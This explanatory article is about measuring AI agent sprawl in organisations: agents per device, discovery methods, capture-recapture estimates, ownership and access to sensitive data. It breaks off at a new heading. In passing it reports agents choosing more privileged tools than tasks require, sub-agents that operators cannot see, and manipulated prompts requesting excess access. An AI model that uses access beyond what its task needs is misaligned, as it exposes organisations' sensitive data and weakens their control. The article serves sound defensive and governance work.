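# Measuring AI agent sprawl in organisations: agents per device, access to sensitive data, alerts and time to revoke

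## What agent sprawl is and what can be counted

Agent sprawl is growth in the number of AI agents in an organisation beyond those it has listed, assigned to owners and kept under control. The term spread during 2026, as software makers released tools that let staff build agents without programming skills. Companies have had similar trouble with cloud subscriptions that departments bought without telling anyone and with user accounts that stayed active after their users left. Unlike a forgotten subscription, which mostly holds data, a forgotten agent can send email, change customer records or run commands overnight, often under a person's name.

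An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, whereas a simple chatbot only returns text. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search, a database query or a command. The model selects one, the program runs it and passes back the result, and the model selects again until the task is done. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds two features that matter for counting. Designers can set triggers that start an agent without anyone asking, and some agents create sub-agents to handle parts of a task. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards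 and Technology (NIST), defines agents by their capacity to decide and act "with limited human supervision". It excludes systems that only look up documents before answering, though some vendors sell these as agents.

### Where agents run

The most familiar agents on laptops are coding agents. A developer installs one and opens it in a folder of source code, and it reads and edits files and runs commands with the developer's rights on that machine. Agents for people who do not program have followed. Infobae's *Anthropic vendió Cowork para democratizar la IA* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, names Claude Cowork, from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenClaw, an open-source tool that appeared in November 2025. A device, called an endpoint in security products, is a laptop, desktop or server that the organisation manages.

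Other agents run in a tool vendor's cloud instead of on the laptop. A person builds one on a web page with the vendor's low-code tool, by describing the task and choosing data sources. IBM, which sells software for managing agents, gives Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce as examples. Microsoft's *Agent sprawl is the next identity sprawl* reports that more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies have active agents of this sort, citing Microsoft's own research.

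Organisations also acquire agents through the software they buy. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) forecast that 40% of business applications would include agents for specific tasks by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in August 2025. An update can add such an agent to a product that a company bought years earlier for another purpose.

Lastly, engineers deploy agents on company-owned or rented servers. The IT services firm Cognizant (2026) runs more than 200 specialised agents behind a single chat window for its 350,000 employees. Server agents probably have an identifiable owner more often than other agents, since somebody had to deploy them, but they can also easily create sub-agents that no one registers.

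### How an agent goes unlisted

A hypothetical company has 5,000 laptops and 6,500 known agents, and each agent takes about 200 actions a day. A payroll analyst there spends every Monday morning merging spreadsheets, so a colleague recommends a desktop agent, and the analyst installs it. The download is free, so the finance department doesn't receive a purchase order. Staff are allowed to install programs, so IT doesn't receive a request. As a result, the agent is missing from the company's inventory, which lists the owner, purpose and access of each known agent.

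The agent needs a login to open the spreadsheets. An identity is the name under which a system recognises a person or program, and a credential is anything that proves a right to access a system, such as a key, password or token. The agent has neither, so it uses the analyst's. The analyst signs in through a browser window, and the company's sign-in service gives the program an access token, a usually short-lived credential that works until it expires or the system refuses it. This exchange commonly follows the OAuth standard. Booth and colleagues note that OAuth is also the primary method of authorisation in the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools and data. The file store then treats the agent's requests as the analyst's.

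Over the following weeks the analyst connects the agent to email, a calendar and the customer database. For the database, a colleague in sales pastes in a key that the whole sales team shares. Each connection brings permissions, the rules that let an identity read, change or delete something. An agent's effective permissions are everything it can do with its own, inherited and borrowed permissions combined. This agent's own settings let it run commands on the laptop. It inherits the right to read payroll from the analyst, who is in the finance group, and borrows the right to alter customer records from the sales team. Nobody at the company decided that one agent should have access to both payroll and customer records, which are sensitive data, meaning data that the organisation has classed as harmful to disclose or alter.

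Every request from the agent ends at an enforcement point, where a system such as a database, an application or a gateway in front of several systems allows or refuses it. Enforcement points are part of an approach to security called zero trust, which NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* describes as protecting individual resources, such as services and accounts, rather than network segments. According to Cloudflare's *Everything you need to know about NIST’s new guidance*, a vendor's summary of a later NIST publication, the enforcement point opens, monitors and eventually ends the connection between a requester and a resource. In the example, the payroll database checks the token, finds the analyst's name and an expiry date still in the future, and returns the records. The check works as designed, but it cannot expose an unlisted agent because nothing in the request marks it as coming from one.

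Some months later the analyst moves to another department, and their manager removes them from the finance group, which should eventually end the agent's access to payroll. The sales team's key belongs to no individual, so the procedures for people who change jobs or leave won't cover it. The agent still runs each Monday, but the only person who knew its purpose has stopped reading the results. To prevent this, Microsoft recommends that every agent have a named human sponsor who reviews its permissions and confirms that the organisation still needs it.

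IBM distinguishes sprawl from shadow AI, the use of tools that the employer has not authorised, because agents that the IT department approved also add to sprawl if teams deploy them without coordination. Duplication is a large part of sprawl. In Futurism's *Oops*, an account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, Michael Friedlander of Magnum Ice Cream expects "a lot of people having the same types of agents" because anyone can make one. IBM also describes sprawl as often a failure to retire agents. Sub-agents are even harder to list. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents may start secondary tasks and sub-agents in ways that operators cannot always see.

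The same guidance recommends that developers give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys, that operators keep a registry and periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and that systems deny access to any agent or key not in the registry. This would work well for agents on servers, but it would not have caught the payroll agent, which presented a listed employee's token and a listed team's key. Denying access this way depends on agents having their own identities, and the standards for that are unfinished. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues were still asking whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to tie it to a human's identity. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page at NIST's NCCoE, lists its status as soliciting comments. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the February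 paper used "AI".) After reading the public's comments, NIST observed that identity management has had many of these difficulties for decades.

### Gartner's forecast and other published counts

The most widely repeated number on agent sprawl is Gartner's (2026) forecast that an average global Fortune 500 enterprise will have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. That would be at least a ten-thousandfold increase in three years, or more than twentyfold a year on average.

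Gartner has not published its method. Its announcement contains no definition of an agent, no sample and no calculation, and refers clients to two reports for further reading. Computerworld's *Gartner sees untamed growth in agentic AI* (2026) comes closest to an explanation, calling the 150,000 a ballpark figure that Gartner drew from several surveys and its own data. It is also unclear which companies the figure covers. "Global Fortune 500" could mean the Fortune 500, a list of American companies, or the Fortune Global 500, a list of much larger companies from around the world, and IBM and Infobae both dropped the word "global" when they repeated the figure. An average can also hide a few companies with enormous numbers and many with modest ones. The forecast is reasonable evidence that a prominent analyst firm expects very fast growth, but it does not reliably show how many agents any given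 company has or will have.

Reported numbers of agents vary widely between organisations. The dialysis provider DaVita told the Wall Street Journal its employees had created more than 10,000 agents, according to both Infobae and Futurism, and the credit-scoring company FICO said its 3,500 employees create dozens every day. Cognizant, with a hundred times FICO's staff, reports a little over 200. IBM quotes a Salesforce report that puts the average organisation at 12 or more. Growth alone is unlikely to explain such large differences among figures from a single year. More likely, DaVita was counting small personal automations made by individual employees, while Cognizant was counting shared services that a central team runs for everybody.

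Gartner's April 2026 announcement also stated that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance in place for AI agents. The figure appears to come from a survey that Gartner (2025) ran in May and June 2025 among 360 managers of IT applications, at organisations with at least 250 full-time employees in North America, Europe and Asia/Pacific. The 13% are those who "strongly agreed" that they had the right governance structures. Many others may have agreed less firmly. On another question in the survey, 12% strongly agreed that agents would replace applications within two to four years, and a further 34% somewhat agreed. The finding therefore shows that few managers were confident in mid-2025, but not that 87% thought their governance inadequate. It also predates most of the growth that people now cite it to explain.

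### What a usable measure needs

To compare two of these numbers, or one company's number now and six months later, a reader needs to know the unit, denominator, time window and coverage of each.

If ten employees each use the same sales assistant, the company has one agent or ten, depending on whether it counts designs or running copies. Sub-agents raise the same question. The definition of an agent can also make a large difference. In Gartner's 2025 survey, 75% of respondents were piloting, deploying or had already deployed some form of AI agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, which need no human oversight.

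Dividing the number of agents by the number of employees or devices makes it easier to compare organisations of different sizes. Cognizant's 200 agents come to about one for every 1,750 employees, while a company of 50 people with 200 agents would have four per employee. The denominator has to suit the agents. The invented company has 6,500 agents and 5,000 laptops, or 1.3 agents per laptop, but that figure means little if half of the agents run in a vendor's cloud.

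Depending on the time window, a count can cover all the agents employees have created, only those that exist today, or only those that have been active recently. DaVita's 10,000 is a running total of agents created, and FICO's dozens a day is a rate of creation. At two dozen each working day, the least that "dozens" can mean, FICO's staff would create around 6,000 agents in a year, but the daily rate can't be used to work out how many would still be running at the end of it. If a third of the invented company's 6,500 agents had done nothing for a month, a count of agents active in the past month would be about 4,300.

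Coverage is the share of the real agent population that a method of discovery can see. With a known coverage, the correction is a simple division:

real number of agents = agents found ÷ coverage

If the invented company's methods detect 80% of its agents, the 6,500 it knows about imply a total of about 8,100. If they detect 40%, the total is about 16,300. Coverage is hard to know because it depends on how many agents nobody has found. Comparing a registry with a scan of live agents, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends, turns up running agents that no one registered and registered agents that no longer run. It still misses any agent absent from both lists, like the payroll analyst's. A count reported without an estimate of coverage is a minimum, and it may rise because scanning improved while the number of agents stayed the same.

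Each of the four measures in common use has to meet these requirements. Agents per device is the number of agents on an organisation's managed devices divided by the number of those devices. Access to sensitive data is the number or share of agents whose effective permissions extend to such data, whether or not they have ever opened it. Alert frequency is the number of warnings that monitoring software raises about agents in a given period. At the invented company, those warnings are drawn from 1.3 million actions a day. Time to revoke runs from the decision to remove an agent's access until every enforcement point refuses the agent. Time to stop runs from the order to halt an agent until its running work has ended. It has to be measured separately because an agent can lose access to one system and carry on working in another.

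## Counting agents and agents per device

To count agents per device, an organisation must first find the agents, and no single record lists them all. IT and security teams mostly work from four kinds of record: scans of the software on each device, records of logins and tokens, logs of network traffic, and the administration pages of software the organisation has bought.

### How organisations find agents

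A device scan uses a program that the IT department already runs on every managed laptop, usually its security software. The program checks what is installed and running, compares names and file locations with a list of known agents, and sends the matches to a central page. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint does this, and each entry gives the agent's name and version, the device, the user, and the dates when Defender first detected the agent and last updated the entry. Discovery needs no setup but works only on enrolled Windows devices that have a particular licence and run Defender's antivirus in active mode. The security company CrowdStrike sells a competing product, Falcon Guardian, which lists both running and dormant agents, according to CrowdStrike (2026). It is also available for macOS and Linux.

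Scans like these detect commercial products well but are bad at finding home-made agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compared the traces that two agents left on one Windows workstation. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, left all six kinds of evidence that the study looked for, including its install path, its configuration folders and the time of its last activity. A short Python script that behaved the same way left only a connection to an AI provider and a command shell that it had started. A scanner that works from a list of products would detect only Python, which many developers have anyway. Device scans also miss agents that run in a vendor's cloud, and Canale and Soulis's own detector missed agents inside WSL 2, a Linux system that runs within Windows.

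Recognising agents by their behaviour would avoid the need for a list, but Canale and Soulis explain why this is difficult. An agent holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages, but so does an ordinary package installer. For any agent, someone could write what they call a behavioural twin, a program with the same pattern of processes and connections that talks to a service with no AI in it. A detector that looks only at the pattern must treat both alike, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the twin.

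They tested the argument five times on one workstation with 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 ordinary workloads. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also checks the remote service against a 184-entry catalogue of AI services, flagged no twins and found every agent in most runs. They acknowledge that the test is too small to rank detectors, and that richer signals, such as the rhythm of a model's streamed replies, might separate an agent from its twin.

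An agent that ran intermittently turned up in about one scan in three. If each scan had that chance independently, one scan would find about a third of such agents, and eight hourly scans across a working day would find 96% of them at least once. A company could therefore report nearly three times as many intermittent agents by counting all those found during the day instead of only those found in the latest scan.

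Login and token records cover agents wherever they run, as long as the agents obtained access through the organisation's sign-in service. When a person approves an application's request for access, the service typically records the application's name, the person and the permissions. Okta, which sells sign-in software, has a browser plugin that captures these approvals. The record shows that a program received a token, but not whether an AI model chooses the program's actions, so an agent and an ordinary calendar tool can look the same. Agents that use borrowed credentials leave no approval record. In the payroll example, the sign-in service would probably have a record of the analyst approving the desktop agent, but no record of the sales team's key.

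Network logs come from a proxy that handles an organisation's web traffic, or from a gateway that agents use to reach AI models. Analysts compare the destinations in the log with a catalogue of AI services. Microsoft's catalogue of cloud applications has more than 31,000 entries, but its product cannot discover anything outside the catalogue, as Canale and Soulis note. A proxy log shows that a laptop contacted an AI provider but not which program did so, so an approved application and an unapproved script can look identical. The proxy can also miss traffic from laptops because they spend much of their time outside the office network, and an agent whose model is stored on the laptop produces no outside traffic. A gateway can record more about each request, but it receives requests only from agents configured to use it, and users of most agents can change the destination with a single setting.

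Administration records are probably the most complete of the four within a single product, because the vendor's system hosts the agents it lists. The Microsoft 365 admin centre includes agents made by Microsoft, partners and the customer's staff. However, Microsoft warns that the only drafts administrators can see are those from Copilot Studio, and that agents on other companies' platforms appear only once those platforms are connected. Microsoft uses the registry for its own agents, which number in the hundreds of thousands according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). Its IT staff still check the entries and settle discrepancies with the product teams. An organisation that buys software from ten vendors may have ten such lists, each with its own definition of an agent.

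### What counts as one agent

Even a perfect scan would not settle what to count. A developer might install one coding agent, keep it open in 15 project folders and restart each copy once during the day. Each session might hand parts of its work to three sub-agents, and all the sessions and sub-agents would use the developer's own login.

| Unit | Count for this developer | What makes it rise |
|---|---|---|
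| Installed program | 1 | Installing another agent |
| Running process | 15 | Opening the agent in another folder |
| Session started that day | 30 | Restarting the agent |
| Sub-agent started that day | 90 | Splitting the work into more parts |
| Identity of its own | 0 | Giving the agent its own login |

Microsoft defines a local agent as a combination of a user, a device and an agent type, so a developer who uses Claude Code in 15 folders on one computer has one agent, while a developer who uses it on two computers has two. A scanner that counts installed components could also give a higher count. Canale and Soulis found Claude Code on their workstation as two versions of an editor extension, a package and a launcher script.

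Microsoft's unit suits agents per device because every agent belongs to exactly one device and the count stays the same when somebody opens another folder. It gives little indication of how much the agents do. A team planning how much activity it will have to monitor is better off counting sessions or sub-agents, and a team that has to cut off access needs to know the agents' identities.

Published figures can differ greatly for this reason alone. CrowdStrike (2026) reported in March that its software had detected more than 1,800 distinct AI applications on customers' devices and nearly 160 million instances of them, or almost 90,000 instances per application. Redmond Channel Partner reports that Cowork, a single agent in Microsoft's registry, has 58,000 active users inside the company. Other counts include assistants that may not take actions for anyone, and so may not be agents. *Omnissa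 study finds AI surge & endpoint security gaps* (Williams, 2026) reports that use of AI assistant applications rose nearly 1,000% in a year on devices managed with Omnissa's software, and that 97.5% of the managed phones and tablets had Copilot.

### CrowdStrike's 18,000 agents and three larger ratios

In August 2026 a Fortune 500 company turned on CrowdStrike's agent discovery, which found 18,000 agents active on its devices on the first day, although the company had approved only 300. Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, reports that CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, cited the figure at the start of a keynote introducing Falcon Guardian. The agents included the coding tools Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and Kiro.

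The difference between the two numbers is 17,700, but CrowdStrike would not say how many of those agents were shadow AI. An agent can be missing from an approved list without staff having broken any rules, if nobody has reviewed it yet or if the company allows the tool and doesn't list each copy. The two numbers may also count different things. Guardian lets customers approve types of agent, and if the 300 were approved types or projects while the 18,000 were copies on devices, the gap would be weak evidence of unauthorised use. Columbus's account doesn't include the number of devices, so nobody can convert the 18,000 into agents per device. It would be 1.8 on 10,000 devices and 0.18 on 100,000.

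Columbus also found a ratio of roughly 90 agents per employee in CrowdStrike's investor briefing. CrowdStrike attributed the ratio to outside research it did not name. At that ratio, the customer with 18,000 agents would have 200 employees, which is implausibly few for a Fortune 500 company. The figure must include far more agents than a device scan finds, perhaps agents in the cloud or instances that exist for a few minutes.

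Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) reports 109 machine identities per person, 79 of them AI agents. Machine identities also include service accounts (logins that belong to software), certificates, tokens and other secrets. Palo Alto Networks, which sells identity software, commissioned the research firm Vanson Bourne to survey 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers in March and April 2026. The figures are self-reported, and many organisations cannot say how many agents they have.

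The breakdown is also hard to reconcile with the previous year's result. Palo Alto Networks' *How to Assess Maturity When Machine Identities Outnumber Humans 109:1* (2026) gives a total of 82 machine identities per person for the year before. If 79 of this year's 109 are agents, only 30 are older kinds of machine identity, so the older kinds have fallen per person unless agents already made up at least 52 of last year's 82. It seems more likely that respondents now count as agents some automation they used to classify differently, or that the survey question changed. At 79 agents per person, a company of 1,900 people would already have the 150,000 agents in Gartner's forecast for 2028.

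The ratio of 144 non-human identities per person comes from Entro Security, which sells software for managing the logins and keys that programs use. Cabra (2025), in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl*, explains that Entro analysed over 27 million of these identities in the first half of 2025. Entro measured real systems, unlike Palo Alto Networks' survey, but all of them belonged to its customers. Entro Security's *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) puts the ratio a year earlier at 92, so it rose by 56%. Cabra also reports growth of 44%, apparently in the number of identities. If so, the number of people in the sample must have fallen by about 8%, and part of the rise in the ratio probably came from a change in which customers Entro measured.

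Okta repeats the 144 figure in an article on securing AI agents, without naming Entro. The figure includes agents and every other program with a login, such as an old backup script. All three ratios are per person, so none of them measures agents per device.

### Agents per device at the invented company

The invented company uses Microsoft's unit to count agents. Its device scan finds 6,000 agents on 1,500 of its 5,000 laptops. The other 3,500 laptops have none, so the median is 0, although the mean of 1.2 agents per laptop could suggest that almost everybody has one. The mean on the 1,500 laptops with agents is 4.

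These figures are connected:

mean per laptop = share of laptops with an agent × mean on those laptops

1.2 = 0.3 × 4

If the mean rose to 1.8 over six months, agents might have spread to 45% of the laptops at 4 each, or the same 30% might have gone from 4 to 6. The company can tell which happened only if it reports the share of equipped laptops alongside the mean. It would want to respond differently in each case, since spreading use calls for training and a list of approved tools, while six agents on one laptop may mean that nobody removes old ones. Some concentration is normal, because developers often use several tools. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's measurements of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 43% of developers ran two or more AI coding environments.

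The denominator should include only laptops that the scan could check. If 1,000 of the 5,000 laptops were Macs and the scanner worked only on Windows, every Mac would appear to have no agents. The mean for the checked laptops would be 6,000 ÷ 4,000 = 1.5 agents per laptop. Including the Macs would also make the mean fall whenever the company bought more of them.

### Estimating the agents on neither list

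The company also has a gateway log. For the same 5,000 laptops, the log lists 2,000 agents, of which 1,500 are also in the device scan. The company therefore has 6,000 + 2,000 − 1,500 = 6,500 known agents. We can use the overlap to estimate how many agents are on neither list with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch and count how many have marks. Here the scan is the first catch and the gateway log is the second.

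| | In the gateway log | Not in the gateway log | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the device scan | 1,500 | 4,500 | 6,000 |
| Not in the device scan | 500 | unknown | unknown |
| Total | 2,000 | unknown | N |

The scan's coverage is 6,000 ÷ N, where N is the real number of agents. Nobody knows N, but the gateway log provides a test of the scan. Of the 2,000 agents in the log, the scan found 1,500, or 75%. If the scan was as likely to find an agent in the log as any other agent, its coverage of the whole population is also 75%:

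6,000 ÷ N = 1,500 ÷ 2,000

N = 6,000 × 2,000 ÷ 1,500 = 8,000

As before, this estimate divides the count by coverage, which here comes from the overlap between the lists. The result is 6,000 ÷ 0.75 = 8,000 agents, which implies that 1,500 agents are on neither list and that there are 1.6 agents per laptop on average.

The estimate assumes that the two methods find agents independently, which often won't be true in practice. A well-managed laptop has working scanning software, and its user is more likely to have followed the instructions for sending agents through the gateway. On a neglected laptop, both tend to fail. The overlap between the two lists is therefore larger than it would be by chance, and because the formula divides by the overlap, the estimate comes out too low.

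To see the size of the error, suppose the company really has 10,000 agents, half on well-managed laptops and half on neglected ones.

| Laptops | Real number of agents | Found by the scan | Found by the gateway | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well managed | 5,000 | 4,500 (90%) | 1,500 (30%) | 1,350 (27%) |
| Neglected | 5,000 | 1,500 (30%) | 500 (10%) | 150 (3%) |
| All | 10,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

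The bottom row has the figures the company started with. The formula gives 8,000 from them, but the real total is 10,000. The formula works within each group because the methods are independent there. It gives 4,500 × 1,500 ÷ 1,350 = 5,000 for the well-managed laptops and 1,500 × 500 ÷ 150 = 5,000 for the neglected ones. The company should therefore split its laptops before estimating, for example by how recently they received updates. The estimate will probably still be somewhat low, because no split will capture every difference between laptops.

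Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. The scan might list an agent under its product name while the gateway lists it under the name of a key, and someone has to work out that they are the same agent. If 250 of the 1,500 matches went unnoticed, the estimate would rise to 9,600. The two lists should also cover the same period, because an agent removed between the scan and the log cannot appear in both.

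Capture-recapture cannot account for agents that have no chance of appearing on either list, such as a home-made script that uses a model stored on the laptop. A company that suspects it has many of these could have someone thoroughly examine 100 randomly chosen laptops. This is slow, but it doesn't depend on two automatic methods missing agents independently.

Canale and Soulis also quote a vendor's study of its own discovery customers, which found that security programmes detect roughly a third of their organisation's real AI footprint. At that rate, the invented company's 6,500 known agents would imply about 19,500 in total. The vendor benefits from a low figure, and its customers may have bought the product because they knew their records were poor. The company's known agents are 81% of its estimated total of 8,000, but that share is probably too high for the reason already given.

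### Why the count jumps when discovery starts

The CrowdStrike customer went from 300 approved agents to 18,000 known ones in a day because its first scan recorded agents that had accumulated over an unknown period. Okta reports that organisations are finding thousands of previously unknown agents in their initial scans.

Agent counts also make smaller jumps whenever a vendor extends its list of agents. Microsoft (2026) announced device discovery in May with OpenClaw as the first agent it would detect, and said GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code would follow soon. The list has since grown to include command-line agents, desktop applications and editor extensions, and the registry now covers more than 20 types of local agent, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models*.

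The easiest way to separate growth in agents from growth in coverage is to keep the method constant. The company compares the same laptops and the same agent types each month. When the vendor adds new types, the company can count agents with and without them on that day and record the difference as a gain in coverage. Installation dates help where the laptop keeps them, since an agent first detected in July may have been there since February. Defender's first-seen date doesn't solve this problem, because it shows when Defender detected the agent.

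If the method has to change, the company can estimate coverage at both dates instead. Say its scan finds 6,000 agents in January with 75% coverage, and 9,000 in July with 90% coverage. The real numbers are 8,000 and 10,000, and the growth divides as follows:

growth in the count = growth in agents × growth in coverage

1.5 = 1.25 × 1.2

The count has risen by 50%, but the number of agents has risen by only 25%.

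That real growth depends on how quickly staff add agents, how quickly the company retires them and, possibly, how often agents create more agents. Canale and Soulis model this for unapproved tools of all kinds, including the scripts and automations that agents leave behind. In their model the stock of tools grows exponentially, whatever the number of employees, once the following holds:

share of tools that can create others × tools each of these creates per month > share of tools retired per month

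If a tenth of the tools could create others, and each of those created one a month, the company would have to retire more than 10% of its tools every month to keep the total from growing without limit. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how often such tools create others without a person involved, and they don't claim that any organisation has passed the threshold. Their model is still a good reason to record how many agents the company retires each month, which a count of agents doesn't show.

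### Owners and idle agents

A count of agents is more useful alongside the share that have a named owner and the share that nobody has used for 30 days. Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, interviewed ten practitioners and experts in AI governance for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Nearly all of them wanted an inventory that shows which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. Palo Alto Networks recommends that organisations track the share of machine identities with known owners, however advanced their controls are.

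Suppose 3,900 of the invented company's 6,500 known agents have a named owner, which is 60%. The 1,500 agents the company hasn't found have no recorded owner, so the share of the estimated 8,000 is 49%. The share of known agents with an owner will tend to fall each time discovery improves, because newly found agents rarely have one. A manager who saw only the drop from 60% to 50% might think teams had become careless when the scan had in fact found more agents.

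The definition of an owner also matters. Microsoft treats agents as ownerless if the people who created them have left the organisation. The payroll analyst only changed departments, so the agent would still have an owner under this rule, even though the analyst no longer reads its results. A stricter rule would count an agent as owned only if its owner had recently confirmed that the organisation still needs it.

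Measuring the share of idle agents requires at least 30 days of activity records. Microsoft's activity figures start when the customer activates its licences, so an agent that runs once a month may look abandoned ten days after activation. Microsoft also counts a person as an active user when they send an agent a prompt and receive a reply, so an agent that runs on a schedule every night might have no active users. A company that used this figure to find idle agents could delete one that does important work.

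Canale and Soulis's detector scans a device and labels a tool active if it is running or connected at the time of the scan, recent if it has run in the past 30 days, installed if it is merely present, and residue if only leftover data remains. In this scheme, idle agents are those labelled installed. Residue shouldn't count as an agent, but a scanner that searches only for configuration folders could easily include it.

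Some idle agents will turn out to be needed, such as one that prepares tax figures every quarter, so the company should ask their owners before removing any. If an idle agent has no owner, the company could suspend its access for a few months, keep its settings, and delete it if nobody complains. An agent that has no owner but still runs every day needs attention sooner, because somebody may depend on its work and nobody is responsible for checking it.

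## Measuring which agents can reach sensitive data

An inventory can list every agent and its owner without showing what data any of them can read. Borah (2026), in *Governing AI Agent Identities*, describes a customer-support agent that needed to look up only one customer at a time. Its token, created during a two-week pilot from an existing role for connecting systems, could read the entire customer table. The agent kept running with that token after the pilot ended. Borah, who works for the agent-security vendor Akto, thinks most organisations would need days to work out what such a token can reach.

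### Reachable, used and needed access

Three measures of access to sensitive data are easy to confuse. Reachable access covers every agent whose effective permissions extend to sensitive data. Used access covers the agents that opened sensitive data in a set period, such as the past 30 days. Needed access covers the agents that need sensitive data to do their tasks.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a tool that reports reachable and used access separately. In AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, an internal-access finding means that a possible path exists between an identity and a chosen data store. An unused-access finding means that nobody used a role, key, password or permission within a set window. The tool works out possible paths from permission rules and unused access from activity records. Microsoft measures used access with a dashboard of the sensitive data that specific agents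 have accessed.

People use only a small part of the access they have. Oso, which sells software for managing agents' permissions, and the data-security company Cyera studied 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion application permissions. Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) reports that workers leave 96% of their access unused. According to Cyera's *96% of enterprise permissions go unused*, in most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything over 90 days, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. If active workers hold about as many permissions as the rest, workers as a whole use less than 1% of their permissions (4% × 17%), so the 96% probably counts whole applications that people never opened.

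The unit of measurement also matters within a single application. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a sales operations manager with eight types of permission over 500 sales opportunities. Over 90 days, the manager views 15 opportunities and edits 3, using 25% of the permission types but only 3% of the records.

Unused permissions are less of a worry when a person holds them, because most people ignore systems they have no reason to open, while agents are less predictable. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 AI models in 544 scenarios. In over 30% of cases, 6 of the models chose a tool with more privileges than the task required. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies this tendency and proposes training agents to retry a low-privilege tool after a temporary failure and to escalate only as a last resort.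 Until agents do this reliably, they may use inherited permissions that a person has ignored for years.

The access an agent needs is the hardest kind to measure because it depends on the task. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, a program should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *SkillScope* (2026) applies this principle to agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. It points out that the same action by the same skill can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the simpler example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

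Companies have usually granted permissions by job role, since nobody could adjust a person's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that role-based permissions are no longer necessary for agents, because an agent's task arrives as text and software can work out the permissions from it. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) provides 600 invented workplace tasks for testing such software, each labelled with the minimum set of permissions it needs, out of 15. The tasks don't cover fully autonomous agents, which don't act for an employee and so have no job role to start from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that the wording of a task can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may call for more access than the user intended.

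A company without such software can have people review a sample of agents to estimate how many need their access. At the invented company, 1,300 of the 6,500 known agents can reach sensitive data, and 260 did so in the past 30 days. Suppose reviewers pick 100 of the 1,300 at random, talk to their owners, and decide that 30 need the access. The estimate for all 1,300 is then 390, with a likely range of about 270 to 510 because of sampling error.

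| Measure | Agents | Share of the 6,500 known agents |
|---|---|---|
| Can reach sensitive data | 1,300 | 20% |
| Need it for their task (estimate) | 390 | 6% |
| Reached it in the past 30 days | 260 | 4% |

On these figures, about 910 agents could lose their access without affecting any task. The company can't identify them just by checking which agents didn't use their access that month, because at least 130 agents that need it, such as the quarterly tax agent, didn't use it either. Some of the 260 agents that did use it probably didn't need it. For example, an agent looking for a meeting date might search every folder it can open, including payroll.

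Cutting access too far also causes problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises one account of a year of internal agent deployments, in which narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information and broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences. It suggests letting an agent read widely by default and giving the power to make changes to a separate identity with narrower permissions. This would reduce the number of agents that can alter sensitive data but do little to reduce the number that can reach it.

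### Searching for effective permissions

No single system records an agent's effective permissions, so software has to work them out. It usually treats the organisation as a graph, in which arrows connect points representing agents, credentials, identities, groups, roles (named bundles of permissions) and data stores. An arrow means that whoever controls the first point can also use the second. To find what an agent can reach, the software follows the arrows outward from that agent until it finds no new points.

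For the payroll analyst's desktop agent, the search would run as follows:

| Round | Points added | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyst's token, sales team's key, analyst's laptop account | The agent holds both credentials and runs commands on the laptop |
| 2 | Analyst's identity, sales team's service account, files on the laptop | Each credential stands for an identity, and the laptop account can open the files |
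| 3 | Finance group, customer database | The analyst belongs to the group, and the service account can change customer records |
| 4 | Payroll-reader role | The finance group has this role |
| 5 | Payroll records | The role can read them |

The search found two sensitive data stores, but the agent counts once. If a file on the laptop contained a saved password, the password would become another point and the search would continue from there. If the analyst left the finance group, the arrow from the analyst to the group would disappear, and a new search would find only the customer database.

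Mapping the paths from agents to data is not enough to measure access, because several rules can apply to the same request. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* describes effective permissions as the intersection of all the policies that apply, including those attached to the identity, those attached to the data store and limits set for the whole organisation. If the payroll-reader role covers every payroll table but a company-wide rule forbids access to the executives' table, an agent with that role can read every payroll table except that one. Each extra rule on a path can only narrow the agent's access, but access from separate paths adds up, so an agent with two modest credentials can end up with more access than any one employee has.

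The search can also start from the data. With AWS's tool, the customer selects the data stores that matter, and the tool lists the identities with access to them. This is probably the quicker place to start for a company that can name its most sensitive stores.

### Access that passes through an agent to other people

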